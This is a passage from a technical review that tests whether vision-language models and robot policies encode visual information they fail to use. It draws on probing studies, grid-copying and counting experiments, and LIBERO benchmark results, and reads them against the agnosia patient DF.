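$$\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} < -2.$$

Published norms existed for 24 of the tests, and norms for the others came from 60 volunteers who took them online. One test had no usable standard deviation. On the remaining 50, GPT-4o and Claude each had 18 deficits and Gemini had 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person would fall below the deficit cutoff on about one of the 50.

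The cutoff is harsh on tests where healthy people make almost no mistakes, and one of the batteries has only five trials per test. If, hypothetically, healthy people averaged 98 per cent on such a test with a standard deviation of 5, a model that made one mistake would score 80 per cent, which is 3.6 standard deviations below average. Some of the deficits may therefore reflect a single mistake. But chance mistakes would fall on different tests for different models, and these three models largely did well on the same tests and badly on the same tests.

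The three models did badly at comparing the orientation, length and position of simple elements. They also had trouble with continuity (joining separate fragments into one contour) and occlusion (where one shape hides part of another). They named isolated letters and shapes as well as people did, but did much worse when the letters and shapes overlapped. On two tests, one with hidden contours and one with occluded shapes, all three scored below chance. Yet they slightly outperformed people at recognising objects, even from outlines and silhouettes.

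This profile is very rare in people. To recognise a kettle from its outline, a person has to perceive the outline's form, so brain damage that prevents someone from comparing two simple lines usually severely impairs recognition too. DF could name very few line drawings. AC used colour to compensate for his difficulty with shape, which would not have helped with a silhouette.

Training captions are a plausible explanation. They often name the objects in pictures but seldom mention that two lines are parallel, so a model can learn to name kettles without learning to compare edges. Some models also seem to need less shape information than people do to name objects. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-NEXT, an older open model, correctly named 67.5 per cent of objects in photographs. Accuracy fell only to 65.2 per cent when they shuffled patches of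 the photographs, which destroys the overall shape, but to 52.4 per cent when they kept the edges and removed colour and texture.

The clinical comparison has two limitations that matter for a test modelled on DF. Most of the naming tests were in the recognition group, where the models did well, so the models may simply be better at naming than at comparing. The models also gave every answer in words, so the scores cannot show whether they failed to encode the tilt of a line or encoded it but failed to report it. To distinguish between these, researchers need models whose internal activations they can inspect.

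### Copying a coloured grid

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that gives a model almost no cues for guessing the answer. The model receives a picture of an $N \times N$ grid of randomly coloured cells, with a key such as white = 0, red = 1, blue = 2, and has to write out the grid as rows of numbers. The picture is always 512 pixels square, so a larger $N$ means smaller cells. The two scores are the percentage of grids with no mistakes and the percentage of individual cells that are right.

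The whole-grid score can fall suddenly as grids get larger, for purely arithmetical reasons. If each cell is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a whole $N \times N$ grid is right with probability $p^{N^2}$. At $p = 0.99$, that is 44 per cent for a 9 × 9 grid and 2 per cent for a 20 × 20 grid. The table therefore gives both scores, with whole grids first, for grids of three colours.

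| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 65.6 | 0.0 / 41.5 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 100.0 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 87.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 100.0 | 94.3 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 47.3 / 84.3 |

GPT-5-mini's collapse at 9 × 9 is real, since it also got a third of the individual cells wrong. By 20 × 20 it did no better than random guessing among three colours.

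On the largest grids, 20 × 20, Gemini-3-Pro got 84.3 per cent of cells right, and nearly half of the grids were perfect. The others must therefore have averaged only about 70 per cent. If the errors had been spread evenly, practically no grids would have been perfect. The errors look more like the result of a failure that occurs in some grids and not others, such as losing track of position, than of blurred vision, which would cause a few errors in every grid.

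Two open models did much worse. At 12 × 12, InternVL3.5-8B got 35.6 per cent of cells right and Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0 per cent, when guessing gives 33.3. (Some of the whole-grid figures for Qwen can't be correct. For 4 × 4 grids, Zhang and colleagues report that it got no grid fully right but 96.6 per cent of cells. A 4 × 4 grid with one mistake has 15 of 16 cells right, so a model that always makes at least one mistake can't exceed 93.75 per cent. The cell figures are safer, because a second set of results gives a similar one.)

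Because these two models are open, Zhang and colleagues could look for the colours in the image encoder. They froze the encoder, took the vectors it produced for each picture and trained a small probe on 8,000 grids to give the colour of each cell. On new 32 × 32 grids, the probes for both models got 100.00 per cent of cells right, after rounding. Qwen's probe got every cell right in 96.2 per cent of grids. A probe could therefore recover the colours of 1,024 cells from the encoder of a model that could barely beat guessing on 144.

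### Does "digital agnosia" fit?

Zhang and colleagues call this gap digital agnosia, after the neurological condition. They are right that missing information in the encoder cannot explain the model's failure at 12 × 12. But the name also suggests that the model has the picture and cannot perceive it. The comparison between probe and model is too uneven to establish that.

The probe was trained on 8,000 grids with the right answers, while the model had only an instruction. The probe may therefore have done better partly because it had practised the task. A fairer comparison would train the whole model on the same 8,000 grids and measure how much of the gap remained.

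The probe's task was also much easier than the model's. Qwen's encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and each cell in a 32 × 32 grid fills exactly one patch. The probe therefore had to tell three colours apart, one patch at a time, and the experimenters' software put each answer in its place. The model had to find every cell in order and keep track of its place in the grid. Qwen's probe, too, was less accurate when cells straddled the patches, getting only 75.1 per cent of 20 × 20 grids fully right, a smaller share than with the much denser 32 × 32 grids.

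Writing out a long answer also causes errors. In the two open models, accuracy declined towards the right and the bottom of the grid, as expected if the models gradually lost their place while writing. GPT-5.2's errors at 20 × 20 formed horizontal stripes. With ten colours instead of three, the accuracy of Qwen's probe on 48 × 48 grids fell from 72.3 to 54.4 per cent, as expected with more colours to confuse. But on 6 × 6 grids the model's own accuracy rose from 69.6 to 82.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more varied grid has more landmarks, which make it easier for the model to keep its place. If so, much of the model's difficulty is in copying out the grid.

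At the largest grid sizes, even the reply format may cause failures. GPT-5-mini got 0 per cent of cells right at 32 × 32, where guessing would give 33 per cent. This score is not evidence about the model's vision, because replies that the scoring program could not read counted as zero, and the protocol limited replies to 2,048 tokens, barely enough for 1,024 numbers separated by commas.

A simple check is to ask about one cell at a time, such as the colour in row 7, column 4. If the model answered correctly, it would have access to the colours and its problem would be transcription. If it still failed, the case for a perceptual gap would be much stronger.

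Some of the results support a bottleneck after the encoder. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL use the same encoder design, and Zhang and colleagues give one probe score for both. Yet on 12 × 12 grids the larger model got 62.4 per cent of cells right and the smaller one 35.0 per cent, so the extra accuracy must have come mostly from the language model. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 has a far larger encoder than the 14-billion one, and probes recovered more from it, but the larger model was less accurate on 12 × 12 grids, at 39.6 against 46.2 per cent.

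The Grid2Matrix result also differs from DF's case in an important way. The evidence that DF's brain registered the slot's tilt is that she turned the card to match it. In Grid2Matrix, only the experimenters' probe used the colours of a dense grid.

### Encoder, projector or language model

Between the encoder and the answer lie the projector and then dozens of language-model layers. Researchers disagree about which of these loses the information.

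Chandhok and colleagues trained probes at three points in several older VLMs and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the models' written answers. The table shows the percentage correct for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on projector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
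| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For breeds and counting, nearly all the visual information was still present after the projector, and the loss appeared in the language model. For dogs, Chandhok and colleagues trace this loss to training. Only 0.17 per cent of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 concerned dog breeds, so the language model had little opportunity to learn which visual vectors go with "Norfolk terrier". In another model, InstructBLIP, some of the information reached the language model's output, where a probe identified 60.7 per cent of bird species, but the written answers were right only 13 per cent of the time.

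The last row of the table runs the other way, and Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder is responsible for poor spatial understanding. Their own numbers count against this. Let $Y$ be the true spatial relation, $Z$ the full set of vectors from the encoder, and $A$ the answer. For a given question, the model learns about the picture only through $Z$, so

$$I(A; Y) \le I(Z; Y).$$

The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 74 per cent of the spatial questions correctly, while a language model without the picture got 25.6 per cent, about what guessing gives. Since the answer cannot contain more information about the relation than the encoder supplied, the encoder must have supplied enough to get 74 per cent right. The probe got 50.5 per cent, so it missed much of that information.

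The probe probably failed on left and right because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over the whole picture before giving them to the probe. Averaging does little harm when the question is what breed a dog is, but it loses information about where things are, which a question about left and right needs. A successful probe is therefore better evidence about an encoder than a failed one.

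Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, place the loss earlier, where the encoder passes information to the language model. They gave three open VLMs scatter plots with between one and 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour. Probes recovered the points' coordinates from all three encoders with 100 per cent accuracy. But when the models had to list the coordinates, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on the crowded ones.

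When LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision were then given the correct coordinates as text, they became much better at tasks such as finding the distance between two points. Since they could calculate from written coordinates, weak arithmetic was not their main problem with the plots. This resembles the argument that DF's poor copies were not due to an inability to draw, since she could draw from memory. However, the correct coordinates made performance worse on judgements about a whole cloud of points, such as whether two variables are correlated.

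The three VLMs differed in how easily the coordinates could be decoded from their language models. In LLaVA-OneVision, the coordinates were much harder to decode from the language model than from the encoder. In LLaMA-3.2, they became easier to decode across the language model's layers, but never as easy as from the encoder. In InternVL3, which also listed coordinates almost perfectly, they stayed fairly easy to decode throughout. Losing this information between the encoder and the language model is therefore not a general property of VLMs.

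This may not hold for all visual information, even within one model. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, also studied LLaVA-OneVision. They examined the image values, the vectors that supply visual information to the words of the answer, and used them for tasks such as outlining an object or finding the same point in two photographs. The best image values in the language model did better on all six tasks than the vectors it received from the projector. For outlining, performance improved up to the middle layers and then dropped steeply, perhaps because the later layers are preparing the words. So Tartaglini and colleagues found that exact coordinates fade inside the same language model in which Liu and colleagues found that outlines become clearer. One reason for the difference may be that Liu and colleagues reported the best of many sets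 of image values, and the model may not rely on that set when it answers.

Studies also disagree about whether multimodal training improves the encoder. Liu and colleagues found that the original encoder, before it was trained as part of LLaVA-OneVision, did better on all six tasks than the trained encoder and projector together. Zhang and colleagues found that training helped Qwen's encoder. On 32 × 32 grids, their probe got 75.4 per cent of cells right from the original encoder and 100 per cent from the trained one. Both findings could be right, since Qwen's training included many charts and tables, which resemble grids, and Liu and colleagues measured the trained model's vectors after the projector.

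According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that the problem arises after the encoder when models judge depth or match points between pictures. Liu and colleagues found a gap later in the process. In a third of the questions about artistic style in BLINK, a visual benchmark, the right information was present in the language model but missing from its answer.

### Arrows that a probe can barely find

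Some reported gaps are much weaker than the grid and scatter-plot results. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, drew diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about them. The model named the colour of shape A correctly 95.5 per cent of the time, but gave the correct direction of the arrow between A and B only 53.9 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

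Yoshida and colleagues' first probes gave misleadingly good results. A probe for the colour of shape A reached 100 per cent on some patches by predicting the patch's colour without identifying the shape as A. To prevent this, they added diagrams with no shape A, for which the probe had to classify the shape as missing. The Grid2Matrix probe had no such requirement because its only task was to predict the local colour.

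With this correction, Yoshida and colleagues still report that the arrow's direction is decodable. But in the image encoder, even the best patch in each layout scored close to chance. With 200 test diagrams per layout, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of several hundred patches could reach 60 per cent by chance. The evidence from the language model is stronger, because signals for most features became much easier to decode at the words that name the shapes as the model processed the question. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern.

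They also tested whether the model used the information the probes had found. They overwrote the vectors at patches where the probe did better than chance, and separately at the same number of random patches. In the later encoder layers, overwriting the informative patches lowered accuracy on questions about a node's shape by about 50 percentage points more than overwriting random ones. On questions about an arrow's direction, the choice of patches made almost no difference, but the model was already close to guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Linear probes also capture arrow direction poorly, according to the paper's appendix. The arrow result is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes an answer it fails to report.

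### Seventy-five stones

Counting makes it easier to separate failures to detect objects from failures to give their number. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, used pictures of black and white stones on a Go board. They trained a probe to decide, for each position on the board, whether there was a black stone there. Adding up its decisions gives what they call the hidden number, $N_H$. If $N_G$ is the true number of black stones and $N_P$ is the model's answer, then

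$$\text{vision gap} = |N_H - N_G|, \qquad \text{language gap} = |N_H - N_P|.$$

If the board has 75 stones, the hidden number is 75, and the model answers 49, then the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26 (75 − 49).

They first built a small VLM so that they could control its training. They taught it to count up to 99 characters in text but showed it boards with at most 49 black stones. It counted stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy dropped to zero from 50 onward. The probe had also been trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, yet its vision gap stayed at zero up to 120.

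The experimenters used the probe to find 75 separate stones and then added them up themselves, so the result does not show that the model encoded the number 75. The model would still have to count the stones, so the language gap includes counting as well as putting the result into words.

A second experiment deals with this objection better. Pang and colleagues trained the model to judge whether a board and a string of characters contained the same number of items, again using at most 49 stones. When tested on boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was correct more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, although it could not give the right number for any of these boards. The model's own behaviour therefore shows that it had some information about quantity.

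This experiment comes closest to the card-and-slot test because the model did better on one kind of response than on another to the same picture. It could match quantities to some extent but failed to name them. DF's pattern was different, since she failed at matching too. The model's result is closer to the popular but mistaken picture of DF as someone who sees things but cannot say what they are.

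The failure to name also has a plausible explanation in the training data. No picture in training had a correct answer above 49, so the model could have learned to treat larger numbers as wrong answers to questions about pictures. Its errors fit this explanation. It often answered 49, the largest correct answer for any training picture, or gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or wrote nothing.

That explanation works less well for Qwen3-VL-32B, a large model with ordinary training. On smaller boards with up to 20 black stones, its accuracy declined above five stones and was close to chance above eight. The average vision gap stayed below 0.1 of a stone, and probes found the stones with over 99 per cent accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model. Pang and colleagues conclude that the loss occurs when the model converts a quantity to a number word. But they did not repeat the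 comparison task with Qwen, so the model could equally be failing to add up the stones.

### The three-legged ostrich

A model's prior knowledge often makes one wrong answer much more likely than the others, which was not the case in the examples so far. Ostriches have two legs, so a model asked to count the legs in a doctored picture of a three-legged ostrich will usually answer "two".

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied 197 pairs of pictures of this kind. Each pair has a normal picture and an edited one with a different correct count. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited one.

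They trained a probe at every layer of the language model to read the count from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They classed the correct answer as suppressed if, at some intermediate layer, a probe with more than 90 per cent accuracy on held-out pictures gave the correct count a probability above one half before the familiar count overtook it permanently. Among the answers that followed the familiar count, 49.8 per cent met this test in the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model.

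In roughly half of the smaller model's errors, and a higher share of the larger model's, probes could read the correct count partway through the model, but the model still answered with the familiar count. In the remaining errors, the probes did not find the correct count, and the model may have failed to register the extra leg. The probes might also have detected traces of image editing, since an ostrich in an edited image probably does not have two legs.

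To find out when the picture starts to affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran the 3-billion-parameter model on a normal picture and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the last token with those from the edited picture. They measured the change in

$$t = \text{logit}(\text{correct count for the edited picture}) - \text{logit}(\text{familiar count}),$$

where a logit is the score the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. Replacing the activations as they entered layer 27 of 36 raised $t$ by 0.067 on average. Replacing them just after that layer's attention step, in which the last token collects information from the others, raised it by 0.227. At the final layer, the rise was 0.301.

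The experiment is good evidence about where the edit takes effect, but the effects are small. A rise of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the correct count, relative to the familiar one, by $e^{0.301} \approx 1.35$. If the familiar count started out twenty times as likely, it would still be about fifteen times as likely after the rise. The last replacement gives the model everything it had at that point from the edited picture, so 0.301 is also roughly how much the extra leg shifted its answer in ordinary use.

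Zhou and colleagues place the decisive stage late in the language model. This agrees with Pang and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with a loss at the hand-off to the language model. The tasks may explain the difference, because an exact coordinate can get lost at the hand-off, whereas the visual evidence of an ostrich's third leg has to compete with the model's strong expectation that ostriches have two.

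They also measured how often answers that do not depend on visual detail score well on ordinary benchmarks. They blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks step by step until even outlines disappeared, and counted the answers that stayed the same at every step. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, an average of 32.2 per cent of answers stayed the same. On RePOPE, a test of whether models can tell if a given object is in the picture, about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3 per cent of those were correct, even though overall accuracy had fallen to 56.8 per cent.

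On RePOPE, a model that gives the same answer after the picture is blurred may still be using the picture. If it looks for a dog in the blurred picture and finds none, it should answer "no". Blurring would therefore change its correct answers about present objects from "yes" to "no" but leave its correct answers about absent objects unchanged. With roughly equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, about half the answers would stay the same, nearly all of them correct, and overall accuracy would fall towards 50 per cent. The actual results were close to this.

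### What more training changes

If the visual information is present but the language model has not learned to use it, training the language model should improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the normal and edited pictures, changing only the language model and leaving the encoder as it was. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6 to 65.2 per cent, so the encoder must already have supplied enough information to tell many of the edited pictures from the normal ones.

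But the training pictures came from the same benchmark, with 30 slightly varied copies of each. The model could have learned to recognise particular doctored pictures of ostriches without learning to count legs. Testing it on new animals with new alterations would show whether it had learned to count.

Tartaglini and colleagues ran a larger test, fine-tuning models on up to 100,000 training examples of scatter plots. Accuracy on their tasks rose from 54.2 to 77.7 per cent for LLaMA-3.2, from 59.4 to 77.9 for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1 to 85.9 for InternVL3. They infer from the remaining errors that the design of these models may impose a limit. That is possible, but the models may only need different training. The gains of around 20 points show more clearly that a good part of the original gap came from too little training on such tasks.

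Newer models have narrowed the gap without any such special training. GPT-5-mini copied none of the 12 × 12 grids correctly, GPT-5.2 copied 94.3 per cent, and Gemini-3-Pro copied all of them. Those last two models are about a year old, and GPT-5.5 has since done far better than GPT-4o on the paired pictures of VisualFLIP. The list of deficits from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

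The remaining errors are harder to classify. When Gemini-3-Pro miscopies a 20 × 20 grid, researchers outside Google cannot probe its encoder to check whether it encoded the colours. They can only vary the question, for instance by asking for one cell instead of all 400.

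## Whether successful robot actions show visual understanding

DF's hand movements were better evidence of her vision than her words were, because the experimenters had ruled out most other ways her hand could have followed the slot's tilt. If a vision-language-action (VLA) policy picks up the ketchup and puts it in the basket, its success is similarly good evidence that it saw the ketchup only if other explanations have been ruled out too.

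The inference is weaker for a robot because its policy usually learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, often dozens of them for one task in nearly the same scene. If the demonstrators always picked up the ketchup when a certain set of groceries was on the table, the policy can learn to recognise the groceries and repeat the demonstrated movement. It would then succeed without using the instruction, and perhaps without locating the ketchup.

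Most of the evidence here comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each task. In the LIBERO-Object suite, each task has its own set of groceries, so a policy can predict which object to pick up from the scene alone, without the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same kitchen, so the scene does not identify the task. Good policies complete well over 90 per cent of the tasks in both suites, but those scores do not show how they do it.

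### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed one noun in the instruction. If the usual instruction was to put the ketchup in the basket, they might instead ask for the milk, which was in view and within reach. In LIBERO-Object, each of these objects was also in the training data.

They tested two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. They also tested two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as movements. The table shows how often each policy clearly went for an object, and in brackets how often it completed the task with that object.

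| Policy | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated | 13.0% (11.5%) | 86.5% (69.5%) |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% (0.5%) | 96.5% (90.9%) |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% (0.0%) | 98.3% (95.0%) |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% (1.3%) | 96.3% (84.4%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot | 10.8% (5.8%) | 80.8% (74.2%) |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% (3.3%) | 94.2% (90.8%) |

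Each scene held six objects, and all of the policies went for the requested one less often than the roughly 17 per cent expected by chance.

The instruction did have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated random sentence, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success at the original LIBERO-Object task fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. When they asked for a different object, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original task 69.5 per cent of the time. The new noun often disrupted the usual movement but rarely led the robot to the right object.

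In a milder test, they replaced only the nouns, and success in LIBERO-Object barely changed for the two VLAs. That result is hard to interpret because the target's name probably stayed in the instruction for half of the ten tasks. The list of replaceable words includes "basket" and "butter" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "dressing". The experiment with requested objects used a different procedure and does not have this problem.

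Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the two VLAs' activations encoded which object was requested. They averaged the activations at the words of the instruction and trained a linear probe to identify the object named there. The probe was almost perfectly accurate on held-out examples, both before and after the policies' training on the robot tasks. But the instruction included the object's name, so the probe shows only that the policies kept track of the name, not that they found the object in the picture.

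They also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the movement through attention. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the words of the instruction contributed 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO and 9.7 per cent on the real robot. For GR00T, they contributed 18.5 to 23.4 per cent on LIBERO and 13.5 per cent on the real robot. Images or the robot's own state contributed more. In one example, when the request was changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

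An input that receives little attention can still have a large influence. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked parts of $\pi_{0.5}$'s attention. When they prevented the part that generates movements from attending to the instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed 96.5 per cent of LIBERO-Goal tasks, even though only the instruction identifies the task. When they instead prevented the instruction and the images from exchanging information at the earlier encoding stage, success fell to 11.5 per cent. So in $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction seems to reach the movement mainly through the image vectors, and Jiang and colleagues' measure would count that contribution as visual.

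A further analysis fits the idea that the policies learned to identify tasks by their scenes. Before $\pi_{0.5}$ was fine-tuned on LIBERO, its activations for an instruction grouped mainly by the object it named. Afterwards, in the middle layers, they grouped mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues found a similar shift in GR00T, but they say these shifts do not establish why the policies fail.

The policies usually picked up the original object and put it in the basket, which probably requires some use of the cameras, so these results do not show that the policies are blind. Language failed to control their actions, since they encoded the name of the requested object but did not use it to choose a target. A robot that picks up the wrong object in this test may still see both objects well. DF, in contrast, understood the experimenters' instructions but had lost the ability to perceive the slot's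 tilt.

### When policies follow the instruction

Similar policies follow instructions almost perfectly in LIBERO-Goal. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open robot policy OpenVLA that was fine-tuned differently. Given the instruction for another task in the same kitchen, it did that task 97 per cent of the time. In LIBERO-Object, it did the newly requested task in at most 1 per cent of episodes and the scene's usual task in at least 97 per cent, and even gibberish instructions had almost no effect. A single policy trained on all four LIBERO suites showed the same contrast, doing the newly requested task 98 per cent of the time on Goal and 0 per cent on Object.

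Their explanation is that a policy relies on the instruction when the instruction adds information to the scene. Let $T$ be the task in a demonstration, $S$ the scene and $L$ the instruction. The information that the instruction adds is

$$I(T; L \mid S) = H(T \mid S) - H(T \mid S, L).$$

If the instruction always identifies the task, the last term is zero. In LIBERO-Goal, ten equally common tasks share a scene, so the instruction adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. In LIBERO-Object, the scene already identifies the task, so the instruction adds nothing. The same reasoning applied to mirages, but there the question made the picture redundant.

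Xie and Alanwar tried to confirm this by changing the training data. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each task. The square made the instruction redundant, so the policy should have learned to ignore it. Instead, the policy followed a conflicting instruction 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a policy trained without squares. They suggest that the policy never learned to use the square because the original model could already use language well enough to fit the data. Redundancy therefore allows a policy to ignore the instruction but does not guarantee that it will.

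The rates also depend on the policy and the test. In Xie and Alanwar's version of the LIBERO-Object experiment, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task in 28 per cent of episodes, the original task in 30 per cent and neither in 42 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found 11.5 per cent for the requested object and 69.5 per cent for the original. Differences in the fine-tuned versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ or in the test procedures could explain the gap, but nobody has identified the cause. In both experiments, $\pi_{0.5}$ was much worse at following a changed instruction in LIBERO-Object than in LIBERO-Goal, where it did so 97 per cent of the time.

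### Moving and hiding objects

In the experiments so far, the original object, the ketchup, stayed in its usual place. A policy could therefore have recognised the scene and then used vision to find the ketchup, or repeated a movement towards that place. Moving the ketchup helps to distinguish these explanations.

LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, includes this kind of test. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the official results for several policies alongside those for its own policy, Leap-VLA. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites.

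| Policy | Objects swapped | Positions swapped | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.0% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA | 93.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Leap-VLA | 90.0% | 9.5% | 20.4% |

The policies performed well when objects were replaced with new ones, either because they recognised the new objects or because they could do the task without recognising them. They did much worse when positions were swapped, and OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed every time. This is strong evidence that their ordinary success depends on objects being roughly where they were in training.

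LIBERO's standard tests already shift the objects slightly from one episode to the next, and the policies handle that well. Their failure when an object is moved farther therefore does not mean that they replay fixed movements without using vision. They may use vision to correct a familiar movement, but only over a small range. A policy could also locate a moved object correctly but be unable to produce the unfamiliar movement needed to reach it. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could move the object to a place where the robot has practised picking up something else.

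The results for changed goals also cast doubt on the high figures from LIBERO-Goal. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the policy must put the wine bottle on the stove, when in training the goal was to put it on the rack. Most policies almost never succeed at such tasks. The policies that followed 97 per cent of swapped instructions were choosing among ten tasks they had practised, and might only have learned which sentence goes with which movement. The instruction would still control the action, but the policies would not need to understand how its words refer to things in the scene.

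LIBERO-Plus, another modified benchmark, has 10,030 variants that change features such as the camera position, lighting and background. Moving the camera changes most of the image but not the movement the robot needs to make. OpenVLA succeeded in only 0.8 per cent of the camera tests and $\pi_0$ in 13.8 per cent, according to the public results that Yang and colleagues quote. $\pi_0$ did much better with changed lighting, at 85.0 per cent. Leap-VLA did better with camera changes, at 77.2 per cent, than with lighting changes, at 53.5 per cent. It has an extra image encoder that learned about motion and depth from robot videos, which may explain its advantage in the camera tests.

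Training on more varied scenes can fix some of these failures. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data scored 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, against 56.4 per cent for the ordinary version. The failures are therefore evidence about particular policies and their training data, not about a permanent limit on what VLAs can see.

Shi and colleagues instead hid parts of the camera image. When they covered the target object with background, so that it seemed to disappear, average success fell by about 76 percentage points for $\pi_{0.5}$, 60 for OpenVLA-OFT and 48 for OpenVLA. Hiding the robot's own arm reduced OpenVLA's success even more, by about 69 points. Masking the rest of the scene also reduced average success for all the policies.

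So these policies depend on seeing the target, which rules out a movement triggered only by the instruction or the first glimpse of the background. A policy may use the target to work out where to reach, or it may need the target as part of a familiar picture and become unreliable when any important part is missing. Moving the target, unlike masking it, can distinguish between these explanations, because a policy that uses the target's location should move its hand to the new place.

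Shi and colleagues' attention experiments also confirm that current images matter during the movement. When they stopped the movement-generating part of $\pi_{0.5}$ from attending to the images, the model succeeded in 4 per cent of LIBERO-Goal episodes and in none from the other three suites. Under the same restriction, OpenVLA still completed 44 per cent of LIBERO-Spatial tasks and 32.5 per cent of LIBERO-Object tasks. Some visual information had probably already passed into OpenVLA's other activations, since it failed completely when they blocked exchange between images and language during encoding.

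### Requests for objects that are not there

If a robot understands both the request and the scene, it should not start moving when the requested object is missing. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen by giving instructions that named absent objects to a version of GR00T N1.7. The robot started moving every time. In 63.5 per cent of episodes it completed one of the kitchen's usual tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on the stove.

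Instructions to do something impossible had much the same effect. When two versions of GR00T were told to eat the cream cheese or paint the cabinet red, they always started moving, and one completed some other task in 61 per cent of episodes and the other in 73 per cent. With an empty instruction, all six policies that Jang and colleagues tested moved in every one of 200 episodes. Five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested, at rates from 30.5 per cent for Fast-WAM to 94 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$.

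When a robot policy acts even though the requested object is missing, the action is less informative about vision than it seems, because the policy might register that the object is missing but not have learned how to respond. The training data contained only demonstrations of tasks, so the policies never saw an example in which the right response was to stay still. Some data pipelines even delete the moments when the robot is not moving. Mirages in VLMs may have a similar cause.

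Jang and colleagues therefore trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or a string of random letters. The three retrained versions completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with such inputs. But when the instruction named an absent object, they still completed some task in 66 to 70 per cent of episodes, about as often as before. They had learned to recognise inputs that did not look like instructions, but not to check whether the scene contained the requested object.

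Yang and colleagues trained Leap-VLA more directly, teaching it not to move when an object named in the instruction was missing. They paired instructions from other LIBERO suites with kitchen scenes that lacked at least one of the named objects. This reduced movement, but about 41 per cent of video frames still showed activity. When they also trained the model to describe the scene and judge whether the instruction was possible, activity fell to zero, and the robot still completed all 20 feasible tasks.

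In their first attempt at the verbal judgement, the model learned to reject anything in the kitchen, because every impossible example in training came from a kitchen scene and every possible one came from elsewhere. Adding possible kitchen tasks to the training set fixed this. The final version rejected 166 of 180 impossible requests and accepted all 20 possible ones.

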